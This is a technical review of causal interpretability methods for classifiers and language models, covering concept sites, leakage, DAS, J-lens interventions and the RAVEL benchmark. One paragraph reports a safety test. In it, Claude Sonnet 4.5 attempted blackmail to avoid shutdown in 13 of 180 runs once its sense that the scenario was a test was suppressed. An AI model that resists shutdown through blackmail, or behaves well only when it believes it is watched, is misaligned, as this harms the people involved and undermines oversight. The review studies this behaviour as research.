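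The copies remained good classifiers. The BERT copy trained on human edits scored 0.69 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each of the five ratings equal weight, compared with 0.70 for the original. The RoBERTa and GPT-2 copies scored slightly higher than their originals. Training on sampled pairs instead of human edits lowered the BERT copy's score to 0.67.

To find out which losses mattered, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the results for BERT with human edits:

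| Training of the copy | L2 error | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Without concept prediction | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Without interchange | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| No training (the original with the same slices) | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Removing concept prediction raised the error by about 0.02 for all four classifiers. For BERT alone, this could be chance, because the errors varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between training runs. But since the error rose for all four, concept prediction probably helps slightly.

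Without the interchange loss, swaps predicted the original model's behaviour about as badly as if the copy had received no training, even though the concept-prediction loss still trained the copy to make the service label readable from the service slice. As with the handwritten digits, training a site to encode a value did not make the rest of the network use it.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

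In CPM-HI, information about a concept can still affect the output without passing through that concept's site. A concept bottleneck model prevents this by first predicting a value for each concept from the input, then predicting the answer from those values alone. If a person sees that the model has misjudged the service, they can correct that value and get a new rating.

The concept values can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, though. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) calls this leakage. For example, a review bottleneck that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for good service might give 0.90 to reviews that mention high prices and 0.99 to those that don't. A reader would take both numbers to mean "good service", but the final part of the model can use the difference to lower the rating because of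 high prices. Concept accuracy would look excellent, but the explanation "the service was good" would leave out part of the reason for the rating.

The risk depends on how the model is trained. In one approach, one part learns to predict the concepts and another learns separately to predict the answer from the true concept labels. If the first part passes on only zeros and ones, nothing can leak. More often, the two parts train together on the combined loss

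$$\lambda L_{\text{concept}}+L_{\text{answer}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of getting the concepts right. Parisini and colleagues show the effect of $\lambda$ on an artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if either concept is present. With $\lambda=1$, the number for the first concept already varied with the answer and with the other concept. With $\lambda=0.01$, it was a very strong predictor of both, and its distribution looked more like that of the answer than that of its own concept.

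They distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a learned concept value contains more information about the answer than the true concept label does. In interconcept leakage, it contains more information about the other concepts than the true label does. Food and service often go together, so even a service value without leakage will partly predict the food value. Only information beyond what the true label provides counts as leakage.

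The main causes they list are concept representations that can hold too much information, missing concepts, a final part of the model that has the wrong form, and too little weight on predicting the concepts. Missing concepts are especially hard to avoid. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors read from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade would change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

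CPM-HI has at least two of these risk factors. It uses 192 numbers for a concept with three values, and its four concepts omit others, such as price. The interchange loss provides some protection that an ordinary bottleneck lacks. If the service slice also held the price, each swap would bring in the price from an unrelated review and make the prediction worse. The later layers get no signal showing whether a slice was swapped, so they can't use the hidden information only when it comes from the right review. Still, the model may make some errors on swaps because using the hidden information helps it imitate the original, and the losses don't measure how much this happens.

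Restricting the model to clean concept values also loses information. One of the earlier methods in Wu and colleagues' comparison predicts the four concept values and computes the classifier's output from them with a simple statistical formula. Its error for BERT was 0.74, and adding human edits to its training data reduced this only to 0.73. The formula may have been too simple, but four labels are also too coarse to distinguish "a bit slow" from "the worst service of my life".

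### Training for necessity, sufficiency and independence

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combines a bottleneck with training on altered concept states. Its system, CCW-Net, converts the last hidden state of a fixed model into one vector per concept. A vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can express the form the concept takes. A new final part computes the output from these vectors alone, and a vector of length zero contributes nothing.

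Write $h(M)$ for the output given the concept vectors $M$, and $h(0)$ for the output when all of them are zero. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change from $h(0)$ when only concept $j$ has its actual vector. The training adds three main requirements:

- **Necessity:** an absent concept should have no effect. A separate generative model supplies a vector for the concept as if it were present, and putting that vector in should leave the output unchanged.
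- **Sufficiency:** the present concepts should be enough to give the correct output $Y$, so that $h(0)+\sum_{j\ \text{present}}\Delta_j=Y$.
- **Independence:** the separate effects should add up to the total, so that $h(M)-h(0)=\sum_j\Delta_j$.

An optional fourth term keeps one present concept from doing all the work.

Rountree and colleagues then measured how much of the output's response to concept changes came through the concepts labelled as present. The table gives the averages for two control tasks, flying an aircraft behind another one and driving a simulated racing car:

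| System | Aircraft | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 89.8% |
| CCW-Net without the extra losses | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| An earlier design with one number per concept | 50.0% | 33.1% |

Two of the four aircraft concepts and one of the three driving concepts are present at any time, so the earlier design did no better than an even spread over all the concepts, although it predicted the concepts themselves with at least 90 percent accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the new architecture. The extra losses added about six points for the aircraft and two for the car, but the car's gain is well within the variation between runs.

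In a third test, on photographs of birds, Rountree and colleagues compared architectures without the extra losses. They set each of 112 concepts to absent in turn and recorded how much the output changed. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 58.4 percent of the total change came from concepts already labelled absent, even though the model predicted concepts with 97.7 percent accuracy. In CCW-Net, the figure was 8.7 percent. Leakage would produce this pattern in the bottleneck model, because small leftover values for absent concepts would still affect the answer, but the test doesn't show what information those values contained.

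In one of their experiments with faulty labels, 10 percent of the aircraft labels were wrong, and the share of the effect carried by the present concepts fell from 97.3 to 71.6 percent. Concept accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, so anyone training a site from crowdworkers' labels could miss similar damage if they monitored only accuracy.

None of these tasks involves language, and the requirements would need to change to suit restaurant reviews. If a review doesn't mention the service, adding praise for it should usually raise the rating. The interchange loss trains the copy to reproduce that rise, but the necessity requirement would penalise it if applied to a "good service" concept. Independence would also be too strict if terrible food limits the rating however good the service is. A copy trained with the interchange loss can learn such a limit from the original, because its concept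 effects don't have to be additive.

### What a retrained copy says about the original

A CPM-HI explanation comes from the copy, but people often want to understand the original model. This is only a small problem when predicting behaviour, because the error of 0.45 for BERT measures how well swaps in the copy predict changes in the original's output. The error is therefore direct evidence about the original, at least for reviews like those in CEBaB.

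Word scores computed through the copy's service site may not describe the original classifier, because two networks can give the same outputs through different internal computations, and the copy was deliberately trained to change its own. The untrained copy in the loss comparison is the original classifier, and swapping the same slices in it gave an error of 0.80, so those slices did not carry the concepts in the original as they do in the trained copy. If "delicious" raises the rating through service in the copy, the copy's word scores alone can't show whether the original makes the same mistake or the retraining introduced it.

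Wu and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by using the copy in place of the original, so that the explanation concerns the model that makes the decisions. They tested this by comparing the effect of each swap with the change in the copy's own output when it is given the edited review. The error for BERT fell from 0.45 to 0.38 with human edits and from 0.60 to 0.52 with sampled pairs. With human edits, the error also fell for the other three classifiers, to between 0.36 and 0.42.

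So CPM-HI works better for explaining its own predictions than those of the original model, but an error of 0.38 is still substantial. For comparison, in the earlier example of an edit that turned the service negative, predicting only half of the true change gave an error of 0.26. Some of the error is unavoidable with this method because the edited review may call the service dreadful while the source text, which has the same "negative" label, calls it a little slow. Some may also come from information about the service that bypasses the site.

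A team that is building a new classifier and already has concept labels can reasonably replace the original model with the copy. This is less helpful to an auditor who needs to know why a system already in use gave a review a particular rating. Even if the copy has similar overall accuracy, it might have rated that review differently, or given the same rating for different reasons. The copy also starts from the original's weights, so anyone who can't obtain them can't use this method.

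An auditor with access to the weights could also search the original model's hidden states for information about service. The error of 0.80 rules out only the four slices that Wu and colleagues chose, and the information may be elsewhere, such as in a direction that cuts across all four.

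## Finding where a trained model keeps a concept

An auditor has to explain a classifier as it is, so the search for a service site must not change the classifier's weights. Checking every possible site isn't practical. BERT's vector for a single token has 768 numbers, and there are more than 14 billion ways to choose just four of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a common alternative, "what-then-where", in which the researcher first writes down the steps the model might follow, then searches the hidden states for each intermediate value.

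*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a fast way to find where a trained model keeps a concept. DAS uses gradient descent instead of testing candidates one by one. It can also find a concept that is spread over many units, even if those units help carry other concepts.

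### A concept that no single unit carries

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with another tiny network that computes "and". Its two hidden units are

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1+h_2$ is greater than 1.8. It gets every input right:

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
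| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

$h_1$ depends on both inputs, so the guess that it holds the first input fails when tested. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input across should make both inputs true. But copying $h_1$ across gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false".

If we plot the hidden states on a plane, with $h_1$ across and $h_2$ up, the solution is easy to see. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 always moves the point by the same step, (0.94, 0.34), which is 20 degrees above the horizontal. Changing the second input moves the point at right angles to that. The position along the 20-degree direction is therefore exactly the first input:

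$$y_1=0.94h_1+0.34h_2=x_1.$$

Copying $y_1$ instead of $h_1$ moves the base from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs "true". This direction carries the first input, which neither unit does by itself.

Gradient descent can find the direction in small steps. If the search starts along $h_1$, the swap gives a sum of 1.54. Turning the direction to 10 degrees gives 1.74, and 20 degrees gives 1.88. Turning further would raise the sum more for this pair but cause errors on others. At 45 degrees, the swap copies the source's whole sum and therefore its answer, so the network would wrongly answer "true" with (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source.

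### The search in a larger network

In a larger network, the same search goes as follows:

1. Write a causal model of the task and choose the intermediate value to look for.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates, $k$, that the site may use.
3. Run the network on a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, and rotate both hidden states with a matrix $R$.
4. Replace $k$ of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotate the result back, and let the remaining layers finish.
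5. Compare the output with the causal model's answer after the same swap, and adjust $R$ to reduce the difference.

Let $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ be the two hidden states, and let $D$ be a matrix that keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Step 4 then gives the network the new hidden state

$$h^{*}=R^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h(b)+D\,R\,h(s)\big].$$

If $F(h^{*})$ is the network's output from that state and $C(b,s)$ is the causal model's answer, the search minimises

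$$\sum_{b,s}\text{CE}\big(C(b,s),\,F(h^{*})\big)$$

over all rotations $R$. IIT uses the same kind of loss to change the network's weights. DAS keeps the weights fixed and changes only the rotation, so whatever it finds was already in the network.

The coordinates that stay in place hold everything else about the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that reserves some of them for activity that doesn't affect the output.

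The researcher still has to choose $k$, usually by repeating the search with several sizes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids this by learning a mask along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the source.

Restaurant reviews have no such causal model, so a researcher could use the same target as in CPM-HI training, which is the classifier's own output on the edited review. The researcher would then search for a rotation that makes the swap reproduce the effect of the edit.

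### What the search found

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The network answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true but (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious program for this task first decides whether each pair matches. Using DAS, they found a site for each of these decisions in the first hidden layer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, where guessing would give about 50 percent. A brute-force search through groups of neighbouring units reached 60 percent.

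When DAS searched for the identity of the first object instead, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, which did not confirm that hypothesis. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they are probably a little high.

The second network was a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, such as "taxi" and "car". The program needs to know how the two words are related and whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found both values in the layer 9 vector for the marker at the start of the text, again with 100 percent accuracy. The closest site made of whole units reached 51 percent. (The paper also prints brute-force scores for BERT, but all nine are identical to those for the first network, which looks like a copying mistake.)

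Geiger and colleagues then searched inside the site for the word relation and found that it mostly stored the two words. A smaller part of it carried the identity of one word with about 97 percent accuracy. The later layers could compute the relation from the two words, so swaps gave the right answers even though the site didn't hold the relation as a single value. The same test on the small network found no trace of the individual objects, so that network did store the relation "these two match".

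A service site could have the same problem. It might hold "slow" and "waiter" rather than a judgement that the service was bad, and still pass every swap test. This wouldn't matter for many purposes, but a reader who takes the label literally would misunderstand what happens at that point in the network.

DAS can also find sites that training did not create. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which did no better than chance at the task. DAS could not raise swap accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. With so many directions available, some will produce the required outputs by accident. A good score in a large model therefore needs further checks, and researchers still disagree about what some learned subspaces represent.

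### Neurons, probes, subspaces and learned features

DAS is one of several ways to choose a site. They differ mainly in what the researcher has to supply and how much computation they need:

| Kind of site | Supervision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons or groups of them | Pairs of inputs with the right output after each swap | Many swaps for each group tested, or training a mask that selects neurons |
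| Probe direction | Texts labelled with the concept | Low, with one small classifier per concept |
| Subspace learned with DAS | The same as for neurons | Gradient descent through the model for each concept and layer, often with several sizes |
| Sparse autoencoder features | None to learn the features, but examples or labels to interpret and select them | High, because someone has to train a large dictionary of features and then interpret them |

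A neuron here means one number in a hidden vector. Neurons are the easiest place to describe, but a single neuron can mix concepts, as the "and" network shows. A probe direction can combine many neurons and takes little compute to find, but the model may not use it. DAS chooses a subspace by how swapping its values affects the output, so it needs data on what the output should be after a swap.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features in a large dictionary. These features may include concepts nobody thought to look for, but Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that they may be too fine-grained for the question at hand. Earlier work found that a dictionary might represent Einstein as a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Each feature makes sense, but someone who wanted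 to swap Einstein for another person would first have to find all three. A dictionary could similarly split bad service into features for waiting times, rudeness and wrong orders.

### A shared test in 2025

Researchers usually test these methods on their own tasks, which makes results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, provides common tasks and hidden test data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on it. Entrants in one track tried to find the components that produce a behaviour, while those in the other tried to find where a model holds a named value (a causal variable).

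Both tracks drew on the same four models: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. The benchmark uses only combinations of model and task in which the model gets at least 75 percent of answers right. Its tasks for the causal-variable track are:

- completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt contains the answer
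- answering school science questions
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- recalling the country, continent or language of a city (a dataset called RAVEL)

The faithfulness score is interchange intervention accuracy, as a percentage. For example, if the model is completing "Paris is on the continent of" and the continent site takes its value from a prompt about Tokyo, the answer should change to "Asia".

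The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers and test sets, with the score for the best layer in brackets. "Answer position" is the place of the right answer among the four choices, and "carry" is the 1 carried when adding numbers.

| What the swap replaces | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
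| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| DAS subspace | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | – | 53 (65) |
| DAS with a small neural network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | 81 (94) | – |

On average over layers, DAS beat selected neurons by 5 to 11 points. But for the carry in Gemma-2, DAS scored 35 at its best layer, compared with 43 for selected neurons. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than neurons on all five values, despite the compute needed to train the autoencoder.

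The last two rows come from the only team that entered this track. Both methods add a non-linear step to DAS during training, which raised scores by 8 to 12 points for city attributes, but by only 4 points for answer position and not at all for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods like these can find values that the model doesn't contain, because the method itself can learn to compute them. The simpler version is the safer choice, since it did about as well as the small neural network on the city attributes.

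The choice of layer sometimes mattered more than the kind of site. For the chosen answer in Qwen-2.5, selected neurons averaged 46 over all layers but scored 94 in the best one, almost matching the 95 for DAS. A researcher with little time might therefore do better trying a simple method on many layers than a sophisticated one on a single layer.

The shared task's reported results do not include probe directions. Every task also has one correct answer, so the scores don't measure how well these methods would find a concept that is a matter of opinion, such as the quality of service.

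### Finding concepts without labels

These comparisons all start with a named concept, but Goyal and colleagues look for concepts without labels by asking what would have to change for the model to behave differently.

Their example is a language model that classifies short biographies by whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually outputs "yes" for doctors and lawyers and "no" for painters and teachers. For occupations in between, such as accountant, it outputs "yes" more often for men. The biographies fall into four groups by their probability of "yes", and two concepts, occupation and gender, explain the grouping.

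The method adds a small layer after the language model's last layer. It turns the hidden state for text $x$ into a short list of numbers, $z(x)$, one for each concept. Training has two goals. The numbers should predict which group a text belongs to, and some texts from different groups should differ in only one number. For groups $k$ and $l$, the second goal is to minimise

$$\min_{i,j}\big\|z(x_{l,j})-z(x_{k,i})-\delta_{kl}\big\|^2,$$

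where $i$ and $j$ pick out texts in the two groups, and $\delta_{kl}$ is a learned change with a single nonzero entry. A male accountant and a female accountant, for instance, should differ only in the number for gender.

Goyal and colleagues prove that this recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and scale, under two assumptions. The probability of each group must have a log-linear relation to the concepts. Each concept must also be the only one that can move a text between some pair of groups. Star ratings probably break the second assumption, because better food and better service can both turn three stars into four.

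To test the method, Goyal and colleagues used real biographies but generated the yes-or-no answers themselves from occupation and gender, so they knew which concepts the method should find. They measured disentanglement, which is 1 if each number reflects only one concept, and informativeness, which is 1 if the numbers together capture both concepts fully. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B in the version of the paper submitted for review:

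| Source of the two numbers | Disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' method | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Training to reconstruct the input and predict the group | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| The two autoencoder features that best predict the group | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| The best autoencoder feature for each true concept | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The autoencoder rows give results for the layer with the highest disentanglement, and the last row had the further advantage of using the true labels to choose features. The method also scored 0.80 for disentanglement on Qwen-7B and 0.91 on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, which don't train on the groups.

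Goyal and colleagues also tested the method on a real behaviour, Llama's refusal to answer some requests. They divided prompts into three groups by the probability of refusal and trained the method to produce two numbers for each prompt. When plotted, the harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts separated along two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. They chose these names by looking at the plot, so people still have to decide what the concepts are.

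These tests show that the numbers match known concepts or form sensible groups. None of the tests overwrites the language model's hidden state and checks its output, and in the biography test the answers didn't come from the language model. The method is promising for suggesting concepts, but a researcher would still need interchange interventions to show that the model uses them.

### Swapping concepts in the Claude models

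In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) also worked without concept labels, but they did test their sites by intervening. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and named the concepts using the models' own vocabulary.

For each token in the vocabulary, their method finds a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. It first measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, and averages this over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

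$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into token scores gives one direction per token. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Averaging over prompts matters because a direction that makes the model say "spider" in one prompt may not work in others. The method takes little compute because it needs only one matrix per layer and no further training.

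To test a direction, they exchange two concepts within a single hidden state. This differs from an interchange intervention because the new value doesn't come from a source input. If $V$ contains the directions for "spider" and "ant", the change is

$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\text{swap}(c)-c\big),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two numbers in $c$ say how much of each direction the hidden state contains. The swap exchanges them and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged.

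In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. Swapping it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

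The "ant" direction might have partly encoded the answer, "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, as it should if the model uses the animal to work out the number of legs.

The same direction could also affect the answers to several questions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in only 76, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts whose directions were only weakly active before the swap, particularly numbers. The model may represent those concepts in some other direction.

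Gurnee and colleagues also provide the evidence about probe directions that the shared task lacks. For each hidden concept, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split this direction in two. One part was a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions, which they call the J-space part, and the other was the remainder. They swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

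| What they swapped | Expected new answer |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance. The rest reflected the concept but had little influence on these answers, except through its effect on the J-space in later layers. Word scores computed through the whole direction would therefore include a lot of activity that hardly affects the output.

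A model may also rely on a site for a concept in one task but not in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active in all these tasks, but only some of the outputs depended on it.

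When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the test, but sentiment classification was hardly affected. Rating a restaurant review is more like sentiment classification than like answering a two-step question. A direction that changes the model's answer to "How was the service?" might therefore have no effect on the rating, so a researcher should test the site on the output they want to explain.

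Interventions can still reveal things that the output does not show. In one safety test, the model manages a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After this change, the model called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The concept "this is a test" therefore contributed to the model's good behaviour, although the model usually did not attempt blackmail even without it.

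Two limitations of the J-lens would make it harder to use for concept-aware attribution. It has directions only for single tokens, so a concept such as "slow service" has no direction, although Gurnee and colleagues are working on extensions to longer phrases. It also doesn't show which concepts belong together. For a review that praises the food and criticises the service, the lens might list "food", "service", "good" and "bad" without showing which opinion goes with which topic. DAS avoids this problem if the researcher has pairs of reviews that differ in their opinion of the service, because it can search directly for the site responsible for that difference.

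## Testing that the place carries the concept and nothing else

Whether researchers train a service site or search for one, they select for swaps that produce the right rating. A candidate site will therefore usually do well on such swaps, even if it also carries opinions about the food. To detect this, researchers need swaps that would produce the wrong rating if the site also carried those opinions.

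### Four tests for a service site

Suppose the original classifier gives 3.9 stars to the review that praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter, and 4.8 to the edited version with a friendly waiter. Each score is the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The table lists four tests in a sensible order for running them, with invented results.

| Test | Rating if the site is sound | What a failure looks like |
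|---|---|---|
| Copy the service slice from a review that praises the service | 4.8 | 3.9: the output doesn't depend on the slice |
| Copy it from a review that complains about both the service and the food | 3.9 | 3.2: the slice also carries an opinion of the food |
| Copy it from a review that praises the service, after making the lobster terrible in the base text | 2.9, the original's rating for terrible lobster and a friendly waiter | 3.8: the swap overwrote some of the complaint about the lobster |
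| Copy it from reviews chosen at random, or copy the noise slice instead | No consistent move towards 4.8 | 4.8: almost any disturbance raises the rating |

The ICaCE-Error measures the basic test over many pairs, which should play no part in training or choosing the site.

An easy version of the test with an unchanged service value uses the base text as its own source. With a slice or a rotation, the output cannot change, because the swap puts the same numbers back. A sparse autoencoder can fail even this test, because it rebuilds the hidden state only approximately. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) warns that the larger this error is, the less faithful the method is to the model.

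A stricter version of the test uses two source reviews that both complain about the service, but one praises the food and the other criticises it. If the service slice from the first review consistently produces a higher rating than the slice from the second, the slice is also carrying food information. Some scatter in the ratings is harmless, because the label "negative" covers both slow and dreadful service. The test needs only concept labels, so it is easy to run on thousands of reviews.

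Checking that food keeps its effect takes more care, because the classifier has only one output. Let $x$ be the base review and $x^{f}$ the same review with the food changed. Let $y$ and $y^{f}$ be the versions of these two texts in which an editor has also changed the service. If $P_s$ is the copy with its service slice swapped and $N$ is the original classifier, then the food effect

$$P_s(x^{f})-P_s(x)\quad\text{should match}\quad N(y^{f})-N(y).$$

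Terrible food may lower a restaurant's rating more when the service is good, because there are more stars to lose. A sound site should reproduce that difference, so it would be a mistake to compare the food effect after the swap with the food effect before it, $N(x^{f})-N(x)$.

### Random sources in CPM-HI

CPM-HI passes the basic test, with an L2 error of 0.45 for BERT compared with 0.80 for the same slices in the original classifier. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the source labelled with the required value, using either a random training review or one to which the copy's own probe assigned that value. The table gives L2 errors.

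| Classifier | Human edits: labelled source | Probe-chosen | Random | Sampled pairs: labelled source | Probe-chosen | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| LSTM | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Random sources raised the error for every classifier by far more than it varied between training runs. The prediction therefore depends on what the slice contains, not just on whether it was disturbed.

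A random source sometimes has the required value by chance, so the errors in the table understate the damage. If this happened a third of the time, the sources with the wrong value would have an average error of about 0.83 for the BERT copy trained on human edits, since a third of 0.45 plus two thirds of 0.83 is 0.70. The same calculation for sampled pairs gives 0.81. Both are close to the 0.80 error for slices that were never trained. The true share of sources that match by chance is unknown and will differ by concept, so a cleaner test would deliberately choose sources with the wrong value.

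The probe-chosen sources did as well as the labelled ones, and slightly better in the three transformers trained on human edits, so a team can use unlabelled reviews as sources once it has trained the copy. The result may also mean that some labelled reviews express their value too faintly to be good sources.

Wu and colleagues also swapped slices in a copy with random weights, which could not rate reviews. Its L2 error for BERT was 0.81, about as bad as expected. But its cosine distance was 0.52, better than the 0.59 of the best earlier explanation method, and its cosine distance also beat the best earlier method's for the other three classifiers. A network with random weights probably gives nearly the same output for every review, so its predicted change always points from the current rating towards that output. This is often roughly the right direction for a review with an extreme rating.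 CPM-HI's cosine distance of 0.36 is still clearly better, but a cosine distance of 0.5 would not be evidence that a site carries anything.

The matching control for the site would copy the noise slice when the aim is to change the service. Wu and colleagues don't report this control, which would take little effort and directly test whether the four slices carry different concepts.

### Setting the food to "unknown"

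The closest Wu and colleagues came to testing isolation was an experiment on removing a concept's influence. For each test review, they replaced the food slice in the BERT copy with one from a review that gives no opinion of the food. They then measured how strongly the predicted rating correlated with the food label, and they report that the correlation weakened by 57.5 percent. The other concepts' correlations with the rating also changed, and Wu and colleagues suggest further research on reducing this side effect.

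It is tempting to conclude that the food slice must also carry information about service, noise or ambiance. But these correlations would shift even with perfect isolation, because opinions of food and service tend to go together. Suppose a rating is simply food plus service, with equal weight and variation, and that the two have a correlation of 0.5. Each then has a correlation of 0.87 with the rating. Now remove the influence of food completely:

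| | Correlation of food with rating | Correlation of service with rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| After perfect removal of food | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The food correlation falls by only 42 percent, because service still partly predicts food. The service correlation rises even though the effect of service has not changed. So neither the remaining food correlation nor the changes in the other correlations measure isolation on their own.

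Even so, CPM-HI probably doesn't isolate concepts completely. Many of its training sources praised both food and service, and in one version of the model "delicious" raised the rating through the service slice. Comparing food effects before and after a service swap, as described above, would show how serious the problem is.

### RAVEL and a joint score for cause and isolation

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to measure both properties at once. It covers five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Cities are the largest group, with 3,552 entries, each listing a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Each kind of entity has at least 50 prompt templates, and the researchers generally keep only prompts that the model answers correctly.

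Facts about cities are easier to test than opinions in reviews, because a researcher can ask about each attribute separately. Copying the continent site from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model say that Paris is in Asia, but it should still answer "French" when asked what people in Paris speak.

The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is

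$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso}).$$

By this formula, a site with no effect would score about 50 percent, because its isolation would be perfect and its Cause score would be near zero. A score slightly above 50 is therefore a weak result, and looking at the two parts separately is safer.

Huang and colleagues compared methods on Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023. They tested each method on cities and other entities it had not seen, and separately on new prompts about familiar entities. These were the best scores over all layers, in percent:

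| How the researchers chose the site | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, also trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

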